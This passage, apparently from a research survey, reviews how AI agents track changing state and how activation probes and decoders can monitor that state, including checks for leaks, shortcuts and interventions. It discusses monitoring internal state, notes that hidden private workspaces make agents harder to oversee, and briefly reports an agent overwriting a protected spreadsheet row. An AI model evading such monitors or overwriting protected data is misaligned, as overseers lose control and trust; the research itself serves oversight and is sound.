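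In the stories, each object has its own name, so a model can look up the last sentence that moved it. In N-back, the same letter appears at several positions and the answer depends on how far back it appeared, so searching for the letter also turns up the wrong occurrences. Identical symbols and cups have no distinct names to search for. People have nearly the opposite strengths. Their visual system can follow several identical objects as they move, but they easily lose track of a named object in a story they can no longer see.

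The number of changes may also matter more than the number of entities. Dai and Fan varied the two separately in gemma-4-26b, asking it for immediate answers about objects that swapped places. After one swap, the model always located an object that had just moved, whether there were three, four or five objects. After four swaps, it was right 40% of the time with three objects and 71% with five. Adding objects did not reduce accuracy in this small range, perhaps because each one moved less often. In a broader set of 13 models, turning reasoning on raised tracking capacity in 12, by a median factor of 4.6 across all 13.

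Tracking 300 files under distinct paths is therefore closer to the story task, as long as each command names the file and its destination. Tracking how many of 60 runs of the same command failed is closer to the counting task, and an agent would do better to have a program keep the count. Files called tmp_01, tmp_02 and tmp_03 fall somewhere in between because their names differ only slightly, and none of these experiments tested names like that.

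## State errors in long agent tasks

The tests so far put everything the model needs into a short text and ask about one kind of fact. An agent also has to find the information, decide what it implies and produce something usable, so it may fail even when it tracks state correctly. To learn how often tracking errors cause failures, researchers first have to rule out the other causes.

### State drift

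*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it state drift when an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact although the current version is in its context. In the folder example, the error message from step 5 is still in the context at step 25, so deleting the temporary folder would count as drift.

They identify drift by elimination. A language model acting as judge takes each wrong answer through a list of questions and stops at the first "yes":

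1. Was the needed fact missing from the context? Then retrieval failed.
2. Is the official answer itself unclear? Then the benchmark is at fault.
3. Does the output miss what the question was about? Then comprehension failed.
4. Is the answer right but in the wrong format?
5. Should the agent have said that it didn't know?
6. Does the output give the current value and then draw the wrong conclusion from it? Then reasoning failed.

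The researchers count a remaining case as drift only if it matches an outdated or incomplete version of a fact that still applied. They discard cases that fit no category.

The cleanest results come from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, in a version that puts every needed passage in the prompt so that retrieval can't fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. A DeepSeek judge classified 64% of these failures as drift and GPT-4o classified 56% as drift, but both did so for only 16 of the 36, or 44%. Of the rest, ten were answers to questions the model should have declined, nine had the wrong format and one was a reasoning error. With so few cases, the true share of drift could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

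Fan and colleagues treat their drift rates as upper bounds because people see less drift than the judges do. Two people relabelled 12 failures from several benchmarks, deliberately including many disputed cases. The judge had labelled half of these failures as drift, while one person labelled 8% as drift and the other 25%. On other benchmarks, the share of failures judged to be drift ranged from 19% in travel planning to 64% in shopping.

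Drift accounted for only 2 of the 8 failures on questions about a value that had changed, but for 10 of the 14 on questions that combine several conversations. In one of these, the user had three fish tanks. A 20-gallon tank named "Amazonia" came up at length in two conversations, while a small tank for a friend's child came up once, in passing. When asked for the number of tanks "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", the model answered two. Three items is within even the strict human limit, so a lack of capacity is a poor explanation.

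Turning on DeepSeek's written reasoning for 50 questions didn't help. It corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong, though these changes are too few to show that reasoning does harm. The fish-tank question was one of the seven. An error that comes and goes like this is unlikely to reflect a stable false count of the tanks.

The drift label describes only behaviour, so it can also cover cases like some of the N-back errors, where a model encoded the right information but didn't use it.

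### Outdated values and prominent competitors

The judges agreed fairly well on whether a failure was drift but hardly at all on why the wrong value had won. So Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 synthetic conversations with 322 questions, in which they fixed the cause beforehand. A program generates a series of rules and changes, and replays them to compute the right answer. It also computes what various careless readers would answer, such as one that trusts whichever value comes up most often. The conversations contain five kinds of trap:

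- **Status:** a value changes, but the old one was more emphatic. A user has a rule for where each quarterly bonus goes. After a bonus of $7,017, the user announces a plan to put it into a retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517, which the rule leaves in the current account.
- **Salience:** the right value has a competitor that people mention more often.
- **Sequence:** someone states a total, and then one of its inputs changes. Ten snack packs a week for two weeks makes 20. The user later cuts the order to seven a week, so the total should be 14.
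- **Compound:** several of these happen together.
- **Anti-trap:** the earlier value is still right, and a reader who updates too eagerly gets it wrong.

The table shows the share of correct answers when a model had the whole conversation in its context, and when DeepSeek used StateMem, the same researchers' system of structured records.

| Trap | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-Nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with StateMem |
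|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Salience | 6% | 57% | 22% |
| Sequence | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| Compound | 9% | 11% | 27% |
| Anti-trap | 64% | 62% | 87% |

These scores don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a conversation only if a weak model usually fell for its trap. They are more useful for seeing which wrong answers models give. With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek answered 48 questions correctly. On about 206 others it gave the answer the trap was designed to produce, and on only about four it chose another plausible answer.

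The status errors fit the prediction that old values interfere after an update, but a full test would need to control for frequency and recency, which this evidence does not.

Salience errors are harder to match to the prediction about swaps. Both involve giving a real value that belongs to something else, but the prediction was about confusing similar or neighbouring entities, whereas in salience errors the model picks the wrong entity because it is mentioned repeatedly. GPT-5.4-Nano resisted prominent competitors far better than outdated values, so the two weaknesses probably have different causes. Some test cases don't separate them, however. In one, a research team wants its best-scoring model in the main table. People keep mentioning a model called BERT, while a simpler one improves from 0.338 to 0.695 and overtakes it. An agent that answers "BERT" may have followed the more prominent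 name or may still be using the simpler model's old score.

The human analogy doesn't help explain the sequence errors. When a model answers "20 packs", it gives a total that was correct when someone stated it, and nothing prompted the model to recalculate it. The model hasn't necessarily lost the weekly amount or confused it with another. A spreadsheet avoids this error by storing which cells each total depends on.

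### Keeping state in records

StateMem stores dependencies in much the same way. After each turn, a language model extracts new facts as short records, each with a source and links to the facts it depends on. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system marks the old one superseded and hides it from the model that will answer. Ordinary code then follows the links and flags everything that may need recomputing. If the order were cut to seven packs, for example, the code would flag the total of 20.

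With DeepSeek, this raised overall accuracy from 15% to 36%. Accuracy was 17% with records alone and 30% when superseded facts were also marked. It was slightly higher (37%) without the links between facts, partly because in long conversations the links led the system to doubt facts that were still true.

Fan and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, a single prompt added when the question is asked. It instructs the model to list every change to the relevant facts in order, with turn numbers, and to state the current values before answering. It also includes rules, such as replacing earlier values with later ones and recomputing totals. They added this prompt to six existing memory and search systems and tested each on 60 questions from StateMemBench. Accuracy rose by 32 to 67 percentage points.

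Much of that gain came from the transcript, which the structured prompt included but the original systems didn't use when answering. The structured prompt scored 15 to 32 points higher than a control prompt that included the same transcript but asked only for a summary of relevant information. On LongMemEval, its advantage over the control was 12 to 25 points for the small Qwen-3.5-9B, but between −5 and +5 points for DeepSeek.

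Both methods target the same careless readings used to generate the traps, so their results on StateMemBench are probably optimistic. The conversations were also short, at most about 15,000 tokens, and the researchers didn't test frontier models as answerers.

A monitor can read such records without a probe, but they can be as wrong as an agent's own notes. Every later step that relies on a wrong record will repeat the error.

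### A secret with nowhere to write it

An agent can keep a record only if it has somewhere to store it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the other party can see everything the agent keeps. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. A model acting as host may choose a word in its reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning before the next turn. The model then has only the public conversation, which can't include the word without spoiling the game.

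Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e _", which fits both "later" and "waved", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "later" and no if it is "waved". The public conversation is the same either way, so a model with no other input is equally likely to say yes in both cases and can't always be right for both words.

Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that no agent limited to the public conversation can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, but an agent could use a fixed rule to derive the same word from the opening message every turn. Its activations at that message would then encode the secret throughout the game.

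The models the researchers tested don't seem to do this. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the board. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest.

Four open-weight models each played 50 games and passed 2% to 12% of them. Some confirmed several words, and others rejected every candidate, including the one they had revealed. With existing memory systems added, the models still passed only 0% to 14%, because those systems store what has already come up in the conversation. When the models could keep all their private reasoning, they passed 82% to 98% of games. They passed 76% to 100% when the program made them rewrite a short private note after every turn, and 12% to 78% when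 they decided whether to update the note.

Notes weren't always enough. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret diagnosis. With the same kind of note, Qwen3-32B passed only 18% of games. Without notes, it often revealed the diagnosis.

Psychology has little to add here, because a person who forgets the word once had one in mind, while the model may never have made a lasting choice. A probe might find a different word at every turn. Most facts an agent handles don't have this problem, because files and settings stay in the environment, where the agent can look them up. The agent's own decisions, such as which of two copies of a file to keep, are more at risk. Private notes would preserve them, but Baldelli and colleagues warn that an unmonitored hidden workspace makes the agent harder to oversee.

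### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 realistic computer tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank site and personal details from an earlier claim. A skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours per task, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent must pass all of them to complete a task. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and averaged a partial score of 54.8%.

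Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

This decline alone is weak evidence of lost state, because an agent has more chances to fail in a longer task. An agent that met each of 27 independent requirements 95% of the time would complete 25% of tasks. With 54 requirements, it would complete 6%, even though it still met each one 95% of the time.

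The researchers tagged the tasks with ten kinds of difficulty. Agents scored lowest on tasks where they had to work out something unstated, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes during the task. Because a low score could have another cause, the researchers also checked whether agents had reached the difficulty and failed because of it. They conclude that all current agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state. This conclusion doesn't separate failures to track information from failures to observe it, since an agent may never have seen the information it needed.

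Individual tasks show how mixed the causes are:

- In a purchasing task, new chat messages change the budget and the approved vendors while the agent works. Agents often stuck to decisions that a later message had overruled. This is drift if the agent had read the message, and a failure of observing if it hadn't. GPT-5.5 also overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet, which needn't involve tracking at all.
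- In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence, but details of daily allowances and attachments had gone wrong by the time it submitted the claim. This is the clearest of these cases of losing track.
- In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up moved between the agent's screenshot and its click. The agent had read the screen correctly, and the information was out of date by the time it acted. Its decoded state would have agreed with its click, so a probe would have found no conflict.

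Agents also spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors, so an early mistake could easily last to the end of the task.

Newer models have greatly changed the headline figures. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard shows Claude Opus 5 completing 44.3% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.7%. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 41.7% completion for Claude Fable 5.1. It also lists a Snorkel AI run of Claude Opus 5 at only 31.4%, and cautions that the tasks and grading changed between releases of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports partial scores on part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1, of 89.3% for that model, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

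The 89.3% includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable to the original 20.6%, but agents have clearly improved within months. None of these newer results breaks completion down by task length or cause of failure, so the original finding about hidden state may no longer describe the best agents.

### Valid actions from a wrong state

A final score also can't show when an agent's state went wrong. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a 2027 conference, try to measure this at every step. From the log of a task, they extract the state that the agent's behaviour implies, *z*, and a correct state, *z*\*. The error is a weighted distance between the two over several components *k*:

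*e* = √( Σₖ *ω*ₖ ‖*z*ₖ − *z*\*ₖ‖² )

They then compare the accuracy of the state, 1 − *e*, with whether the action was valid:

gap = *L* − (1 − *e*)

*L* is 1 for a valid action and 0 for an invalid one. In the folder example, deleting the temporary folder is valid because the folder exists. If the agent's state were completely wrong, the gap would be 1.

The gap was 0.62 to 0.68 on airline-booking tasks. On GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, it reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since *L* can't exceed 1, the average accuracy of the state at those steps was at most about 0.14. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the agents made sensible moves while their state was mostly wrong.

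The method doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Song and Cai use no activations, so *z* is an interpretation of the log and may differ from the model's internal world state. For airline tasks, *z* combines the agent's beliefs about the bookings with its progress, rule violations, uncertainty, tool errors, call history and next planned action. A poor plan can therefore count as a wrong state. For GAIA, the correct state comes from the benchmark's answer, which may be a poor guide to what an agent should know halfway through. An agent could therefore score badly because it hasn't finished its research.

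In a simulated household, agents left wrong states 97% of the time and successful states 82% of the time. Song and Cai infer that false beliefs are easy to escape, but noise in the extraction could also make the labels change this often. The paper doesn't name the model that produced the logs or report checking the labels against its activations.

The measurements also predicted failure poorly. On a set of retail tasks, signs of trouble early in a run predicted a later error with an AUC of 0.616, and task difficulty predicted it about as well.

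## Building a decoder for world state and checking it

To build a decoder that reads an agent's activations instead of its logs, researchers need many examples in which they know the true state.

### Choosing the facts and labelling them

A decoder can report only the facts its builders chose in advance. For the folder-tidying agent, they might give each file one variable with four possible values: temporary folder, archive, backup folder and deleted.

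The facts should also change during the task. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early study of this kind, trained linear probes to recover the contents of beakers after a series of instructions. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, later work found that most of the accuracy reported for such probes came from trivial cases. In the folder example, a file that never moves would be a trivial case, because a probe could get it right by finding the folder where the text first placed it. Files that have moved should therefore be scored separately.

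Labels can come from anything that records the true state, such as a simulator, a database or a test suite. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of agent tasks, logs every change in the environment, including bookings in a travel task and test runs in a software task. A hidden setting decides whether a particular operation takes effect, and the agent sees only what its tools return. *World State Generator* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment and uses a program to inspect the entities in the environment and decide whether the agent has reached its goal.

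When an action fails silently, researchers need to label both the file's true location and the location that the agent's observations support. If the tool returns a blank line after the failed move, a model that reads everything correctly may well represent report.csv as archived. Training the probe only on the true location would then penalise it for reading the model accurately. Where the two labels differ, the agent's observations failed to show the true location.

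*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes one way to produce the observation-based label. A language model reads the log and updates a structured record of the environment, listing any facts it can't determine. The model is instructed to treat missing entries as unknown and never to delete an entry just because a later result doesn't mention it. The model can make mistakes too, so its labels need checking against real folders.

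### Choosing where to read

The 2021 probes read the tokens that first described each beaker. This could work because the study used the encoders of BART and T5, where an early token's representation can include information from later text. In an agent's model it can't, so the tokens just after the file's name in a new command are a better choice.

To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at several layers and keep the best. They need validation data separate from the training and test data, because choosing the layer by its test score inflates that score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) leaves out an older plot for this reason. The choice of layer can make a large difference, as in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, where the best layer beat the last one by 32 percentage points.

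A file name usually takes up several tokens, so the probe also has to combine their vectors. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares several ways to do this. A linear probe can average the vectors *a*₁ to *a*ₛ and take a weighted sum:

score = *θ* · mean(*a*₁, …, *a*ₛ)

An attention probe also learns how much to rely on each token:

score = Σᵢ *wᵢ* (*θ*ᵥ · *aᵢ*), where the weights *wᵢ* are softmax(*θ*_q · *aᵢ*)

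Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. This could help if the location is sometimes easiest to read at the file's name and sometimes at the end of an error message.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can miss information that is present in the model's internal state, as the first linear probes did in the Othello experiments. A more powerful decoder can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from that state, as Liu's may have done.

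John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. In the folder example, a researcher could flip a coin for each file name and use the result as that file's label in every run. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the names. The useful figure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

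Suppose a linear probe gets 88% on the real task and 55% on the control, while a nonlinear probe gets 93% and 90%. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but its selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) is 3 points, compared with 33 for the linear probe, so its success is much weaker evidence about the model.

### Splitting the data and setting a threshold

If an agent issues 30 commands in a run, the 30 saved vectors all come from a run with the same files, folders and wording. If researchers split the vectors at random, most runs end up in both the training and the test data, and a probe can score well by recognising the run. They should split by whole runs instead, and the test runs should include file names and arrangements of files that never appeared in training.

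Shuffling labels can reveal a leak. The researcher randomly swaps labels between runs, retrains the probe and scores it against the shuffled test labels. Without a leak, the AUC should be close to 0.5. The labels from each run have to stay together, because shuffling them one vector at a time would break the link between vectors from the same run and hide the leak.

The probe then needs a threshold, again chosen on validation data. A better AUC doesn't guarantee fewer missed cases at the threshold a monitor will use. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect whether a model's answers to physics questions were sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUC was 0.760 and that of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty was 0.727, but the difference could be chance. When both thresholds were set to wrongly flag 10% of the negative cases, the probe missed 71% of the positive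 cases and the uncertainty measure missed 64%.

### Propositional probes

Training a separate probe for every possible fact soon becomes impractical. With 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, there are 4,260 possible statements about where someone lives, which food they like or what job they do. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) builds these statements from parts instead. This requires only 131 directions, one for each name, country, food or occupation, and a measure of which ones belong together.

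For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method works as follows:

1. **Read the content of each token.** For each value, the researchers average the activations that go with it in the training passages, then subtract the average for its category. This gives a direction *uᵢ*. For a new token with activations *Z*, the probe chooses the value with the largest *uᵢ* · *Z*, or none if even the largest is below a threshold. At "nurse", the occupation probe should output "nurse" and the country probe nothing.
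2. **Measure binding.** The similarity between tokens *s* and *t* is

   *d*(*s*, *t*) = *Z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *Z*ₜ

*U* contains 50 directions, out of 5,120, that carry binding information, and *S* weights them by importance. The method then compares *d*(nurse, Greg) with *d*(nurse, Laura) and picks the name with the higher value. Since "nurse" is an occupation, it outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

To find *U*, the researchers gave two people the same binding identifier, so the model couldn't match each person to a country. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, that together restored the right answer. Swapping two people's activations along the 50 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers. Random directions didn't do this without also disturbing the content.

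The researchers trained the probes on passages in a fixed template, each with six facts about two people. They tested the probes on new template passages, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from such facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. To make the model answer wrongly, they added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" or trained it to give wrong answers in Spanish. The scores below are the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and decoded sets combined. A decoder that found the right contents but paired them at random would typically get three correct statements out of nine distinct ones, or 0.33. The researchers got that score on template passages when they replaced *U* with random directions.

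| Passages | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with the misleading instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the misleading instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the misleading instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

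The instruction that ruined the model's answers hardly affected the probes. Without the instruction, the probes got all six statements right for 97% of template passages but only 55% of stories and 26% of Spanish stories. The researchers also chose the thresholds using some stories and translations, so the harder tests weren't entirely new to the method.

These results are good evidence that a model can encode facts correctly while giving wrong answers about them. But the model was following an instruction or a trained habit and hadn't lost track of the facts. They were also stated plainly in the text, where another program could have read them. The test closest to a genuine mistake used gender stereotypes. The text gave the genders of people in various occupations, but the model tended to answer with the stereotype. The probes showed the same bias, though much less of it, so the stereotype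 seems to have affected both how the model bound genders to people and how it used those bindings.

The method had trouble with more people and unusual word orders. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. When a passage named Alice and Bob, then said where "the latter" lived before "the former", the probes got both countries right 44% of the time, against 25% for random pairing. Requiring each person to have a different country raised this to 76%. None of the passages described a fact that changed, and Feng and colleagues leave state changes to future work.

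*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* describes a table-like index of entities and relations and proposes it as another way to monitor bindings. The index kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled parts of the text, but its position in activation space varied between contexts, so a monitor might have to realign its decoder for each new task.

### Reading without labels

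Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The method needs no labelled examples.

For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change at one token affects the final-layer vectors at that token and every later one. They average these effects over 1,000 ordinary texts to get a matrix *J*. The reading for an activation *h* is then

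word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here norm rescales the vector, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe what the activation contains.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was among its top words in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

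The J-lens can also help show which part of an ordinary probe's direction affects the model's answer. The researchers trained probes for unspoken concepts like "spider" and split each probe's direction into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. A high probe score may therefore come mostly from parts of the activations that have little effect on what the model does.

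The main gap for environment state is binding, or which items go together. A reading of "report", "budget", "archive" and "temporary" wouldn't show which file is in which folder. The J-lens also reads only single tokens, and most file names take several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases, but its method still scores one concept at a time.

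An agent might also act on a fact that never appears in the J-lens. When Claude continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But the length appeared in the J-lens readings only when a question required it. Similarly, an agent running a routine command could use a file's location without that location appearing in the readings.

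Anthropic's examples include progress markers such as "halfway" and the intermediate results of a calculation, which are quite different from an inventory of moving objects. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested the J-lens on a model that reasons about chess without writing its thoughts down, and found that the readings were about 99% similar whatever the board position. This is weak evidence against the method, because the setup fed the model's own vectors back in as input, which the model hadn't originally learned to handle.

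Attempts to replicate the work had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind interpretability team, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. But *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the method did worse than the logit lens, an older technique that applies *W* directly to *h*, at all 11 layers. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the test used at most 150 texts to estimate *J*.

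### A probe that detects two words

In the simplest training data for the folder probe, moving report.csv fails in some runs and succeeds in others, and nothing else happens to the file. So the words "move failed" appear in every run where the file stays in the temporary folder, and in no other run. A probe that detects only those words would have an AUC of 1 on new runs. It would also pass the tests with shuffled labels and control tasks, because it relies on neither a leak nor memorised names.

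Researchers can catch it by adding runs in which the message no longer determines the location:

| What happens to report.csv | "Move failed" in context | True location | Word detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move fails and the agent carries on | Yes | Temporary folder | Temporary folder |
| The move fails, then a second attempt succeeds | Yes | Archive | Temporary folder |
| The move succeeds | No | Archive | Archive |
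| The move succeeds, then a later command reverses it | No | Temporary folder | Archive |

With 100 runs of each of the four kinds, the word detector is right in 200 of 400 runs. Pairing every run that has the file in the temporary folder with every run that has it in the archive gives 40,000 pairs. The detector ranks 10,000 pairs correctly, ranks 10,000 the wrong way round and ties on the other 20,000, so its AUC is 0.5.

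A probe that still scores well must be using more than the message. It could, for example, be relying on the latest result that names report.csv, a slightly better rule that gives the right answer in all four rows. Runs where a command moves the whole folder without naming the file would test for that.

### Comparing the probe with the text

Researchers can't think of every shortcut, so they also train a classifier using only the text of the prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) counts the words in each prompt, gives rare words more weight, and passes the weighted counts to the same kind of classifier as the probe, with the same split of the data. Other versions use pairs of words, short runs of characters or just the length of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence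 of internal information only if the probe is more accurate than both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

Some probes pass this test. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes that predicted which capabilities a query requires were 79% accurate on 220 queries with misleading wording, while three kinds of text classifier were about 62% accurate. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed, and the text control caught 7% to 56%. But that paper also cites a critique by Wang and colleagues in which simple text classifiers detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did. These results concern other kinds of information, so they don't show how well a probe for file locations would work.

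Word counts may also be too weak a comparison. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran published decoding studies, replacing the model's activations with static word vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. The word vectors reproduced results that the original studies had taken as evidence of internal representations. They even passed controls meant to rule out explanations based on wording, such as keyword baselines and texts that never name the property.

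For world state, a probe will always struggle to outperform a strong enough text reader, because a file's location usually follows from the transcript. Checking whether the probe agrees with the model when the model is wrong is more informative. Researchers can ask a copy of the model where report.csv is and keep the runs where it names the wrong folder. If the probe gives the same wrong folder, it is probably reading the model's internal state. If it gives the right folder, either the model encoded the right folder and failed to use it, or the probe computed the location itself.

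### New wording and the model's own scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha's results show how much the setup can matter in such cases. They studied errors on the binding task from *Legible Failures*, this time with six bindings. In one set of tests on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the probe found the right binding in 225 of 272 errors (83%). In another, they used different prompt templates for training, validation and testing, and a decoder of the model's final vector was right on only 14% of 193 errors. The decoders also read different layers, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop, but a monitor will encounter new wording all the time.

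In the test with new templates, Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a decoder only on the model's scores for the candidate answers. It was right on 18% of the model's errors, with no detectable difference in quality from the decoder of the final vector. So when a probe finds the right answer even though the model gave a wrong one, that information may already be in the output scores. For example, suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses A, but someone who sees both scores can always tell which answer is right. A monitor with access to such scores may not need the activations.

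### Changing the decoded state

Even a probe that passes all these tests may be reading information that the model doesn't use, so the last check is an intervention.

Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations away from the answer the model had given and towards the one the probe had decoded. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors. A random push of the same size corrected only 21, so disturbing the model alone wasn't enough. Pushing towards the true answer corrected 241, which suggests that many of the remaining failures came from wrong readings by the probe.

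Counting only repaired errors can miss correct answers that became wrong. At an earlier stage of training, pushing towards the probe's answer reduced overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% because it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Even when a push works, it shows only that the direction can control the answer, because the unaltered model may reach its answers in another way.

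In the folder example, a researcher could push the activations from "temporary folder" towards "archive", then have the model complete "The temporary folder contains" and "The archive contains". If the direction encodes the file's location, report.csv should move from the first list to the second, and the other files should stay where they were. If the probe had learned only to detect "move failed", the push might make the model stop mentioning an error without moving report.csv between the lists.

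## What has been decoded from working agents

Most of the decoders described so far read models answering questions about short texts. A few researchers have applied them to models working as agents. They found readable information about the environment, but it was mostly a rough summary, and some of it may come from clues other than the state itself.

### A map of the maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell. The model reasoned briefly, then moved one cell up, down, left or right towards a goal.

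The researchers saved the residual stream at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three after it. Their probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts what that cell contains. Running it on every cell produces a map.

A probe with one extra nonlinear layer got about 70% of cells right, compared with about 39% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe found the agent's cell 72% to 100% of the time and the goal's cell 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. When the researchers kept only the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, the guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

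Some of the blur may come from the probe's training data. A grid has only one agent and one goal, so the researchers repeated those examples until each kind of cell was equally common. A probe trained on such data learns to treat agents and goals as far more common than they are in a real grid.

Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. That doesn't follow, because the linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For each kind of cell, it computes

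score = *w* · *h* + *u*₁*x* + *u*₂*y* + *b*

where *h* is the activations and *x* and *y* are the cell's coordinates. Any change in *h* raises or lowers the score of every cell by the same amount. To find the agent, a probe has to check whether a cell's coordinates match the position encoded in *h*, which this formula can't do. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. Okcu and colleagues also used a nonlinear probe for position in their maze, but linear ones for whether the agent held the key and whether the door was open.

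The probe's poor reading of walls also doesn't mean the model had lost that information. The probe read only the end of the prompt, and the model could still use attention to retrieve the walls from the grid's tokens during its reasoning.

### Before and after reasoning

The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate. But a decoder's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move from its activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, and a linear probe's average error in estimating the distance to the goal fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 steps. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings to supporting the choice of a move.

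The last tokens before an action are a monitor's final chance to catch a mistake, but in this agent the map decoded from them was worse than the one decoded from earlier tokens. Reading only the earlier tokens would miss any confusion that arises during the reasoning.

From activations before the reasoning, the decoder also predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for picking directions at random. Random picking is a weak baseline, though. An agent in a corridor usually keeps going the same way, so a decoder that identified the first move and then repeated it would also beat 0.1%.

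### Bad moves that fit the decoded map

The researchers then asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its decoded map. They called a move optimal if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze.

Part of this figure is probably coincidence. In an open grid with the goal up and to the right, both "up" and "right" are optimal, so a map that put the goal in a random wrong place would still make many bad moves look optimal. The share was highest, at 88%, in grids with few walls, where several routes are often equally short. It was lowest, at 37%, in mazes without loops, where only one move is optimal. Coincidence would produce the same pattern. A comparison with maps decoded from other mazes would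 show how much of the 57.9% is coincidence.

The reverse case matters more for a monitor. Arghal and colleagues also report how often a move that was wrong on the decoded map was right on the true grid. Their averages imply roughly these numbers:

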